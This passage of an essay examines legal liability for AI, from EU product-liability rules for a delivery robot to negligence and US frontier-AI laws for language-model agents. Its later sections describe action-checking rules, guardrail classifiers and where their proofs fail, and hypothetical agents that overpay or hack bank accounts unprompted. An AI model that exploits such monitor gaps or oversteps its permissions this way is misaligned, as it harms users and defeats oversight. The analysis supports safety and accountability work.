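Once the woman has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. American claimants have long had such access through discovery, but in several European countries it is a large change. According to Reed Smith, Belgium's government has acknowledged that the duty to disclose goes beyond existing Belgian law.

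The court can also require the manufacturer to present its evidence in an easily understood form, which may mean writing new documents. A proof certificate with a million inequalities would be little use to her. A one-page list of what the manufacturer proved, under which conditions and on which assumptions, would show her lawyer at once that the proof depends on the network having detected her.

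If the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence that it should, the court presumes that the robot was defective, so withholding a monitoring log is risky. A manufacturer can disclose only what it has, but having no log can also lead to a presumption of defect. The directive presumes a defect when a product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, and the recitals include products that lack a legally required means of logging.

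Two other presumptions could help her. One applies when an obvious malfunction causes the damage in ordinary use. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes, and a robot that drives into a kneeling pedestrian is fairly similar. The other applies if she faces excessive difficulties, for technical or scientific reasons, in proving a defect or its link to the injury. She then need only show that the defect or the link is likely. The recitals name machine learning as a source of such difficulty, and she would not have to explain how the network works. Finland and Sweden have drafted this condition in looser terms, which could make the presumption easier to obtain there.

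The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions, and a proof and a log can work well together here. Suppose the woman had instead stepped out from behind a parked van, 0.6 metres in front of the robot, and the log shows that the network detected her at once. The proof shows that the planner then braked as hard as the robot could, so the manufacturer has a convincing answer to the suggestion that the robot malfunctioned. She could still argue that the robot should have been going more slowly beside a parked van, because the proof covers only its braking, not its speed beforehand.

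Clear records also let the manufacturer argue that the claimant does not face excessive difficulties. If that argument succeeds, she must meet the usual standard of proof. An opaque system gives her the presumption, so developers benefit from building systems that outsiders can examine, but only if the records show a safe product. In the original accident, the log would show that the network misclassified the kneeling woman as a shadow, so she would have little need for the presumption.

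### Updates after the sale

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. This defence fails if the defect comes from software the manufacturer still controls, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. The manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can send updates.

Suppose the robot reliably recognised people at dusk when it was new, but got worse at it six months later when the manufacturer installed a retrained network. A monitoring log could date the change to the day of the update. Under the old rules, the manufacturer might have had a defence because the defect arose after the robot was put on the market, but that defence no longer applies when the manufacturer's own update caused the defect. The proof about the planner would still hold because the planner has not changed, but any guarantee about the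 old network would need new evidence to cover the retrained one.

The directive does not oblige anyone to provide updates, but a manufacturer that leaves a dangerous fault in place may have to pay for the resulting injuries. It is not liable for harm caused by the owner's failure to install an update it supplied. After the accident, the manufacturer might issue an update that halves the robot's speed at dusk. At that speed, the robot would have stopped within 0.45 metres, before reaching the woman. The update would not by itself prove that the earlier version was defective.

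If an update or continuous learning substantially modifies a product, the recitals treat the result as a new product that enters the market on the day of the change. A robot sold in 2025 could therefore come under the new directive after such an update in 2027, and the ten-year period for bringing claims would start again.

### The defence that nobody could have known

The manufacturer also escapes liability if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Verification research matters most here, because the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the manufacturer knew or what its competitors did.

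Developers that do not use cutting-edge research are much less likely to be liable in negligence than under the directive. A published method that could have found the defect defeats the directive's development-risk defence, even if no company had ever used the method. For a network as small as those in ACAS Xu, a manufacturer would have almost no chance of succeeding with this defence, because a search like Bak and Tran's would have been quick to run.

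A verifier would probably run out of time on the robot's perception network. Recording the timeout would not establish the defence, because the manufacturer has to show that no accessible method could have revealed the problem, and ordinary testing might have revealed it. If the network recognised 99% of people by day and 80% at dusk, a tester could have discovered this by sorting the test pictures by brightness, as Watson and colleagues did for TaxiNet. Near misses in the logs of other robots would be even stronger evidence that the defect was discoverable.

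The date at which knowledge is assessed may also move. The defence refers to knowledge when the product went on sale or while it was within the manufacturer's control, but the recitals mention only the period of control. If a manufacturer sold a robot in 2027 and still updates it, and a verifier released in 2029 could find a fault in it, the defence seems likely to fail from then on, though the wording leaves room for argument.

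Countries may remove the defence for all products if their law already did so, and otherwise only for particular categories of product. Reed Smith reports that Finland will keep its long-standing exclusion of the defence, that Hungary limits the defence for medicines, and that Germany retains it except for genetic engineering. In Finland, evidence about what a verifier could have found would therefore be irrelevant to liability.

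The directive allows courts to reduce an injured person's compensation because of their own carelessness, but not because of a third party's. In *Benavides*, Tesla had to pay only a third of the compensation because the jury blamed the driver for the rest. Under the directive, the two people he hit could have claimed all of it from Tesla, which could then have tried to recover a share from him under national law.

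### What the AI Act requires

The directive lets people claim compensation after an injury, while the EU's AI Act, which has applied in stages since February 2025, imposes duties beforehand. The Act's most demanding technical rules apply to high-risk systems. These include AI for listed uses, such as assessing job applicants, and AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices, mainly where the AI is a safety component.

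Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, must run a risk-management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, reduce them to an acceptable level, and test the system against metrics chosen in advance. The system must also be accurate and robust enough for its purpose. The Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to make it robust, and run-time assurance fits that description quite well. The Act does not require formal proof.

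Human overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, resist the tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it. A stop button alone would not satisfy the purpose of this rule, because the operator of Uber's test car in Tempe could take over at any moment and still did not prevent the crash. The system must also log events automatically, and the provider must collect and analyse data on its performance after the sale. This post-market monitoring follows a whole fleet over months, whereas a runtime monitor has to react within a fraction of a second. The provider can still use the runtime monitor's alarms as data for post-market monitoring.

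None of these high-risk duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also replaced a planned binding template for post-market monitoring with guidance, due by 2 September 2027. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* points out that providers will still need a monitoring system and a plan.

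If a provider lawfully sells even one unit of a system before its deadline, later units of the same type are exempt until the design changes significantly. This gives companies some reason to launch early and then avoid changing the design, even if it needs a better monitor.

The delivery robot would probably count as machinery, which the 2026 amendments moved out of the Act's full high-risk regime. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* instead requires the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. A claimant hurt in 2027 could still rely on a breach of existing machinery rules, but not on a breach of AI requirements that do not apply yet.

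### Why conformity does not settle a damages claim

The Act describes its duties in general terms. Harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, are supposed to supply the detail. If a company follows a harmonised standard listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. With this presumption of conformity, the company does not have to devise and defend its own interpretation of a phrase like "appropriate level of robustness".

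Few companies can use it yet. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. It is therefore unknown to what extent a robustness standard will require proofs or monitors.

Even compliance with a complete set of standards would not protect the robot's manufacturer from the woman's claim. It would support the argument that the robot had the safety required by law, but a product is also defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. The manufacturer has a full defence only if compliance with a legal requirement caused the defect. Harmonised standards are voluntary, so this defence would rarely apply to a robot that cannot detect people at dusk.

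If the woman shows that the robot did not meet a mandatory requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury, the court presumes that the robot was defective. The manufacturer gets no matching presumption in its favor if the robot did comply. American courts rarely treat compliance as conclusive either.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The directive leaves national negligence law in place, and some people harmed by AI will still need it. Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, or damage to property or data. It excludes property used only for work and any data used for work, even in part. Financial loss, discrimination or a breach of privacy is not enough on its own. Companies that only use a product are generally not liable under the directive. If the manufacturer's instructions limited the robot to daylight and a delivery company sent it out at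 dusk, in most countries the woman's claim against that company would be for negligence. The proof would then matter again as evidence of care, and so would whether anyone at the delivery company had read the proof's conditions.

The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for such claims in 2022. Parliament had asked for a civil liability regime for AI in October 2020 (Council of the European Union). The proposal's recitals, which a blog reproduces as *EU AI Liability Directive*, limit it to the burden of proof in fault-based claims, so each country would have kept its own definition of negligence.

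Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and could have presumed a breach of duty if they refused. They could also have presumed that a defendant's fault caused what the AI system did, if that was reasonably likely. In the woman's claim against the delivery company, she would still have had to prove that sending the robot out at dusk was careless and that the robot's failure to see her led to her injury. The court could then have presumed that the careless decision led to the failure. Without that rule, she has to prove this connection under ordinary national law, which would be easy here but could be very hard if the alleged fault were, say, poor training data.

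The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability act (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The Green member Kim van Sparrentak argued that nobody calls a phone charger innovative if it explodes, and that its maker has to pay. The Product Liability Directive already applies this principle to AI products on sale. Her call for liability during testing and development is more significant, because the Directive applies only once a company has put a product on the market or into service, and it is unclear whether a road test like Uber's would count. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) also describes recent incidents during testing as part of the reason for the renewed debate.

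### Strict liability as an incentive to verify

The recitals justify liability without fault mainly as a fair way to share the risks of modern technology. It may also give developers a better reason to look for faults in their systems, because causation is difficult to prove in negligence.

Suppose a manufacturer expects its robots to injure ten pedestrians over the life of the fleet, at a cost of €100,000 each. A monitor for the whole fleet costs €300,000 and would prevent four of the injuries, or €400,000 of harm, so leaving it out is negligent under the Hand formula. But each injured person would have to show that the monitor would probably have prevented her own injury, and on these figures the chance is only 40%. All ten could lose their claims, and the manufacturer would save €300,000 by leaving out the monitor.

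Now suppose the manufacturer is liable for all ten injuries because a robot that hits pedestrians is defective. Without the monitor, it pays €1,000,000 in compensation. With it, the manufacturer pays €600,000 in compensation and €300,000 for the monitor, saving €100,000. No court has to decide whether the monitor was a reasonable precaution. Logs could weaken the contrast by showing which injuries the monitor would have prevented, but a careless manufacturer may not have kept logs.

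Strict liability gives developers a reason to do whatever reduces injuries, which may not be a formal proof. Slowing down robots that operate near pedestrians, for example, might prevent more injuries than a proof would, for less money. This is good for pedestrians, but it means the directive encourages verification only where it finds faults that the developer then fixes, or shows where the product should not operate.

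A more serious objection is that liability may not give companies with little money a reason to invest in safety. If the manufacturer has only €500,000, it loses everything whether it buys the monitor or not, so liability gives it no reason to spend the €300,000. Insurance could restore the incentive if insurers charged less for robots with good monitors, but they would need data on how well the monitors work. The directive does not require manufacturers to carry insurance, though it does require the Commission to report by 9 December 2030 on the availability of product liability insurance.

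Strict liability may also discourage record-keeping. A dated explanation of why a counterexample did not matter can win a negligence case for the developer. In a defect claim, the same record proves that the fault was discoverable, and the developer gets no credit for careful reasoning. The AI Act partly corrects this by requiring logging and documentation for high-risk systems, which is a good argument for having both laws.

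Opponents of further liability rules worry more about the effect on useful products. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member of the European Parliament, said in the October debate that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. That is a reasonable objection to more technical duties, but it overlooks compensation, which the Act does not provide for the woman's broken wrist. A stronger objection is that a robot may injure fewer people than the van it replaces and its maker may still pay more in damages, because in many countries the van's driver is liable only when careless. Holding human drivers liable on the same terms would remove that disadvantage without weakening the robot maker's incentive to prevent injuries.

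## Language-model agents and the care owed by their developers

A language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers turn the model into an agent by connecting it to tools, such as a program that runs code or a bank's payment service. The model proposes an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the model reads the result before proposing the next one. An agent that goes wrong can empty a bank account or wipe a company's files, and the victim may then ask a court to decide whether the people behind it took reasonable care.

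### Why the earlier methods transfer badly

Engineers could write property 3 for ACAS Xu as a few inequalities because they knew what good advice looks like when an intruder is straight ahead. Nobody has a comparable definition of harmless text. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Red-Teaming* that local robustness, the usual substitute, doesn't help much. A photograph of a road still shows the same road if every pixel changes slightly, but text changes by whole tokens, and a single one can turn a payment of $100 into one of $900 or remove the word "not".

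There are also far too many possible inputs to test them all. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) counts about 10^90 possible sequences of only 20 tokens, and an agent that has read a few emails has already processed thousands of tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) treats proofs covering all sequences as infeasible even at modest lengths. Bounds let a verifier cover many inputs at once, but in a deep transformer the errors build up across layers until the bounds are too loose to prove anything useful.

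Whether an action is harmful may depend on where it is taken, so a clear description of the action may not be enough to judge it. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives the example of an agent that adjusts medication doses by itself, which a research laboratory might allow and a hospital might forbid. The developer of a lane-keeping system can list the roads and speeds it is designed for, but an agent's developer can't draw up a similar list, because customers may ask the agent to do tasks as different as booking a flight and reorganising a database.

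### What verifiers have proved about text

The 2026 verification competition included a language benchmark called safeNLP. A language model turns each sentence into an embedding of 30 numbers, and a small network with about 4,000 parameters then sorts the embeddings into two classes. One version recognises people asking whether they are talking to a robot, which matters because EU law requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human. The other deals with medical questions.

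To write a specification, the benchmark's creators reworded each sentence without changing its meaning, using edits that ranged from misspellings to full paraphrases. They then took the smallest box that contains all the resulting embeddings in the 30-dimensional space. The network has to classify every point in the box correctly. Ladner and colleagues report that the two best tools settled all 1,080 properties, proving 418 and finding counterexamples to 662. The networks therefore failed 61% of the properties, although their creators had trained them to be robust on boxes of this kind. The benchmark also exposed errors in the verifiers and accounted for 86 of NeuralSAT's 94 penalties in the competition.

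These results apply to boxes in the embedding space, not to sentences. A counterexample may be a point that no sentence produces, and a new paraphrase may fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. The proof also assumes that the embedding is accurate. If the language model gave a question about robots the embedding of a question about the weather, the theorem would still be true, but the chatbot would give the wrong kind of answer.

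Direct work on verifying language models has mostly concerned GPT-2, a model from 2019 whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) checks whether GPT-2 still picks the same next token when the numbers that encode its input change slightly. For changes of up to 0.002, the method at first certified 54% of 50 samples, using bounds that included a safety multiplier of 1.5. After two certificates turned out to be false, the researchers raised the multiplier to 2, which cut the certified share to 40%. They then found no false certificates on 150 samples from two models. This is reassuring, but it is closer to a tested safety margin than to a proof. The researchers chose the new multiplier after seeing the old one fail, and even 150 fresh, independent samples without an error would leave room for an error rate of about 2%.

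*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) replaces one mechanism in GPT-2 with a small symbolic program to make a proof possible, then proves several properties of the modified model over 1,280 fixed prompts. The paper acknowledges that the proof does not cover unmodified GPT-2. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) runs CORA, one of the competition's tools, on parts of GPT-2 and other models with public weights. *ZonoGPT* (2026), by Duong, Le and Nguyen, which Ladner and colleagues cite, aims at larger models. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (May 2026) said transformer verification was still at a very early stage. No one has come close to proving a useful safety property of a whole commercial model.

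Another approach is to calculate how likely a model is to produce bad text. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, follow the possible continuations of a text and check the probability that they have a given property. To keep the calculation manageable, they consider only the most likely tokens at each step. Suppose those tokens carry 99% of the probability each time. After 100 tokens, the continuations they have followed carry only

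0.99^100 ≈ 37%

of the total. A proof that none of these is harmful would leave the other 63% unexamined, unless the developer also restricted the working model to the same tokens.

Probabilistic model checking suits narrow tasks best. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) applies it to a small GPT-2 that turns the description of a part into an ordered list of operations. Engineers can state which lists break the rules of their field, but nobody can state such rules for conversation in general.

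### Checking an action before it happens

Many of an agent's actions are much easier to describe precisely than the text it writes. A payment, for example, has a recipient and an amount, and software can check both before any money moves. This check works like the monitor in run-time assurance, and its guarantee does not depend on how the language model works.

AgentSpec is a small language for writing such checks. In one of its examples, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, the user's son. The risk is that the agent will pay a different Bob. A rule to prevent this has three working parts:

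| Part | In this rule | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Transfer | Run the check before any payment |
| Check | Not a family member | Look up the recipient |
| Response | User inspection | Pause and ask the user |

Suppose the model proposes to pay a new colleague. This triggers the rule, and a short function checks whether the recipient is on the list of family members. The colleague is not, so the software pauses until the user approves or cancels the payment. If the recipient is the user's son, the payment goes through without the user's approval. Other rules can stop the agent, carry out a predefined action, or tell the model to reconsider. The last response is weaker because it relies on the model again.

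If every payment has to pass through this software and the family list is correct, no stranger receives money without the user's approval. Engineers could prove this property of a short program, however large the language model is. The check is also fast. Wang and colleagues found that checks on a code-writing agent took an average of 2.83 milliseconds, compared with 25.4 seconds for a typical run. In the Hand formula, nearly all the burden would come from writing the rules and interrupting the user.

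They also tested the rules on a simulated household robot. Without the rules, the robot carried out up to 79% of the dangerous instructions in a category. With them, it carried out none in any of the ten categories, but its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule, which stops the robot from pouring liquid onto anything not on an approved list, covered 96 dangerous scenarios.

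The team gave the coding agent 750 risky instructions, and it tried to run code in 422 cases. The rules flagged 333 of those, or 79%, although the paper reports a detection rate of over 90%. Most of the difference comes from two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the fault it had been asked to write. Excluding those categories, the rules flagged 333 of 364, or 91%. When the researchers inspected the flagged programs, they judged about one in six harmless and let them run.

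The researchers had written these rules from descriptions of the risks in the test set, so the results mainly show that rules work against dangers somebody has anticipated. They also had o1, an older OpenAI model, write rules from a few examples. The paper's abstract reports that o1's rules for the household robot had a recall of 71%, or a miss rate of 29%. One rule failed to stop the robot from heating a kettle full of wine, and another banned all pouring, even to water a plant. Current models would probably write better rules, but they would still need information about what the user wants to prevent.

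### A harm that every rule permits

Suppose the user adds a second rule requiring approval for any payment over $500. The agent then misreads a request to send the son $400 a month and sends $400 every hour. By morning it has made 20 payments totaling $8,000. Every payment went to a family member and was under $500, so the software never asked for approval. ACAS Xu failed in a similar way when each advisory satisfied the tested property but the sequence led to a collision.

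A daily limit would have stopped the agent. AgentSpec can enforce one because it can base a check on everything the agent has done so far, but neither the user nor the developer thought to set it. In a negligence case, that omission would be hard to defend because the precaution is obvious and costs almost nothing. Causation would also be easy to prove, because an expert could replay the log with a limit of $1,000 a day and show that the agent would have stopped after two payments.

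Other harms are harder to describe in a rule. A check that searches a program for the usual delete command will miss a program that erases a file by overwriting it with nothing. AgentSpec's experiment doesn't show whether its rule on deleting sensitive files works, because the agent refused all 30 instructions of that kind. An agent can also give a patient dangerous advice in a chat window without calling a tool, so a rule that checks only tool calls would miss it.

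Asking the user for approval is a weak safeguard if the agent asks too often. A person who has approved fifty harmless requests in a row may approve the next without reading it, much as the operator of Uber's test car stopped watching the road.

### Learned monitors

Developers use another trained model to monitor text and actions that nobody has anticipated. A common type, called a guardrail classifier, scores each prompt or answer and blocks it if the score is above a threshold. Developers can measure its miss rate and false-alarm rate, but attackers will look for inputs that the tests did not include, and the failure of one attack does not show that others will fail.

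Kezins and colleagues tried to prove something stronger by verifying only the last step of the classifier. Earlier steps reduce the prompt to a list of numbers, and the last step multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to get a score. The team drew a box around the numbers produced by known harmful prompts and calculated the lowest score anywhere in the box, which takes a single pass through the list.

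A simplified version with two numbers shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the classifier blocks a prompt if

2x₁ − x₂ > 0,

and the known harmful prompts have x₁ between 1 and 3 and x₂ between 0 and 1. The lowest result in that box is 2 × 1 − 1 = 1, so the classifier blocks everything in it. Now add a harmful prompt with x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ = 0. The classifier blocks this one too, since the result is 0.4. But the box must now stretch to x₁ = 0.2, and at its corner, where x₂ = 1, the result is −0.6. The proof fails even though the classifier blocks every known harmful prompt.

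Kezins and colleagues built boxes from 10,000 harmful records for three classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Every arrangement of boxes failed verification. They conclude that the classifiers have safety holes. That is too strong, because they can't turn the failing points back into prompts, and some points may not correspond to any text. The boxes were also a poor definition of harm. In a separate test, a single box for Llama contained only 23% of the held-out harmful prompts, so even a successful proof could have missed most new ones.

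Fitting probability distributions to the harmful records gave better results, with certified coverage of 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT at the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error. Those guarantees depend on new harmful prompts resembling the old ones, and attackers have good reason to write prompts that are different.

Some monitors examine a model's internal activity instead of its text. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses monitors in production that build on tools for translating this activity into words. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) adds that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A claimant could cite that statement against a developer that relied on such a monitor alone, but it would help a developer that added one to action rules and restricted permissions.

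### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more ambitious use of proof. The approach needs a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may put an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling out harm entirely.

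For the payments agent, the world model could contain the user's accounts, regular bills and pending transfers. The specification could require that enough money always remain for the rent. A verifier would then reject the hourly payments because of their effect on the account, even though nobody had written a rule about how often the agent may pay. This is an advantage over checking actions one by one. But if the world model left out a bill due the next morning, the rent could go unpaid despite a valid proof.

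Andrew Dickson (2024) makes the main case against the proposal in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argues that the most serious threats involve systems too complex to model, such as the human body's response to a new virus, and that nobody can measure the starting conditions well enough. His argument is strong for those threats but much weaker for bank payments, where the important quantities are already in a database. AI systems have also become far better at writing proofs since 2024, so writing the proof may soon be easier than modelling the world. They could help draft the world model too, but somebody would still have to check it against the world.

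The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backed the idea with £59 million for a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple designed. The original plan was for AI to help build world models and proofs for particular uses, such as managing an electricity grid. Grids were a sensible place to start because engineers already have good equations for them.

### How negligence applies

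Van der Merwe and colleagues consider it plausible that, under ordinary American law, a developer would be liable for careless development, for an agent's own misbehaviour, or for failing to guard against misuse. In their example of misbehaviour, a user asks a model to make money and it hacks into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended. The developer may be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions against such a malfunction.

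The deployer may owe a duty too. In the case of the hourly payments, one company may have trained the model and another connected it to the bank. The user would probably have a stronger claim against the second company, because it chose the agent's permissions and could easily have set a daily limit. The first company would be more likely to be liable if it had known that its model often misread dates and had told nobody.

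If a criminal misuses the model, the developer may argue that the criminal caused the harm. American courts tend to accept this argument only if the misuse was unforeseeable, and AI companies' own warnings make that harder to claim. But van der Merwe and colleagues note that some courts have protected gun makers even when the misuse was foreseeable, so states may differ on AI as well.

In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that voluntary standards already have legal force through negligence law. Their main example is the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST. A court would probably treat it like an engineering standard, as relevant but not conclusive.

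Few courts have ruled on negligence claims over language models. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. A British Columbia tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded him about C$650 in damages. It also rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The case was small, but it shows how simple a claim against a deployer can be.

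In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host sued OpenAI for defamation in a Georgia court after ChatGPT falsely described him as a defendant accused of embezzlement. The court ruled for OpenAI, in part because he had not shown negligence. He offered no evidence of what a reasonable developer would have done differently, while OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors. The court did not accept that releasing a system known to make mistakes was negligent in itself.

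In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let a mother's negligence and product liability claims go forward. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide after months of talking to the company's chatbots. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided what reasonable care would have required.

### When reasonable care leaves a risk

In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Hawthorne raises the concern that negligence may not be an adequate framework for the harm that agents cause if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to third parties. *Walters* illustrates this concern.

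Suppose an agent would cause 100 losses of $50,000 a year without safeguards. Safeguards costing $2 million would prevent 90 of them, or $4.5 million of harm, so the Hand formula requires them. Preventing the last ten would cost another $1 million but save only $500,000, so a developer can reasonably stop there. The ten remaining victims then bear the $500,000 loss, even though the developer profits from the agent.

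Negligence is still useful, because it requires the safeguards that prevent most of the harm. Driving also carries a risk that care cannot remove, and negligence law has dealt with it for more than a century, with insurance covering many of the losses. Reasonable care can also mean giving an agent less power, for example by letting it prepare payments but not send them. The objection is stronger as an argument about compensation. Strict liability would make the developer pay the ten victims, but the EU's Product Liability Directive would not help them, because it excludes purely financial losses.

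Juries may narrow the gap in practice. Monroy warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat an agent's unexpected conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards. Htin worries similarly about hindsight. A dated record of the developer's reasoning would help here too.

Negligence law works worst for catastrophes, because the losses may exceed everything the company owns. Partly for that reason, van der Merwe and colleagues regard it as a supplement to regulation.

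### What the new laws require

American lawmakers have so far regulated frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) mainly by requiring disclosure. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) summarises the laws in New York and California. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) covers Illinois, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), in the publication Transformer, describes the federal proposals.

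| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main duties | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | No compulsory audit |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | No compulsory audit |
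| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar to the other two | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in Congress | Accept liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties | Government evaluators inside companies |

None of these duties requires formal proof, action rules or any other particular method. The three state laws also don't set a general standard of reasonable care. California's comes closest, because large developers must follow the frameworks they publish, but each company largely decides which commitments to include in its framework.

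The state laws could still affect a negligence case. Courts often treat the breach of a statute as strong evidence of carelessness if the statute was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Leaving out a monitor that the company's own framework had promised might well have caused the claimant's injury, while reporting an incident a week late rarely would have. From 2028, the Illinois audits may also show whether a company followed its framework.

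The SAFE AI Act would change much more. If its liability rule does not require proof of carelessness, the ten victims in the example could recover their losses from the developer. The Act would also let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. But the draft has only one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

These laws target the largest developers. New York's duties, for example, apply to frontier developers with annual revenue of more than $500 million. The laws would not cover a small company that connects someone else's model to its customers' bank accounts. If the company forgets to set a daily limit, its customers will probably have to rely on ordinary negligence law or their contracts.
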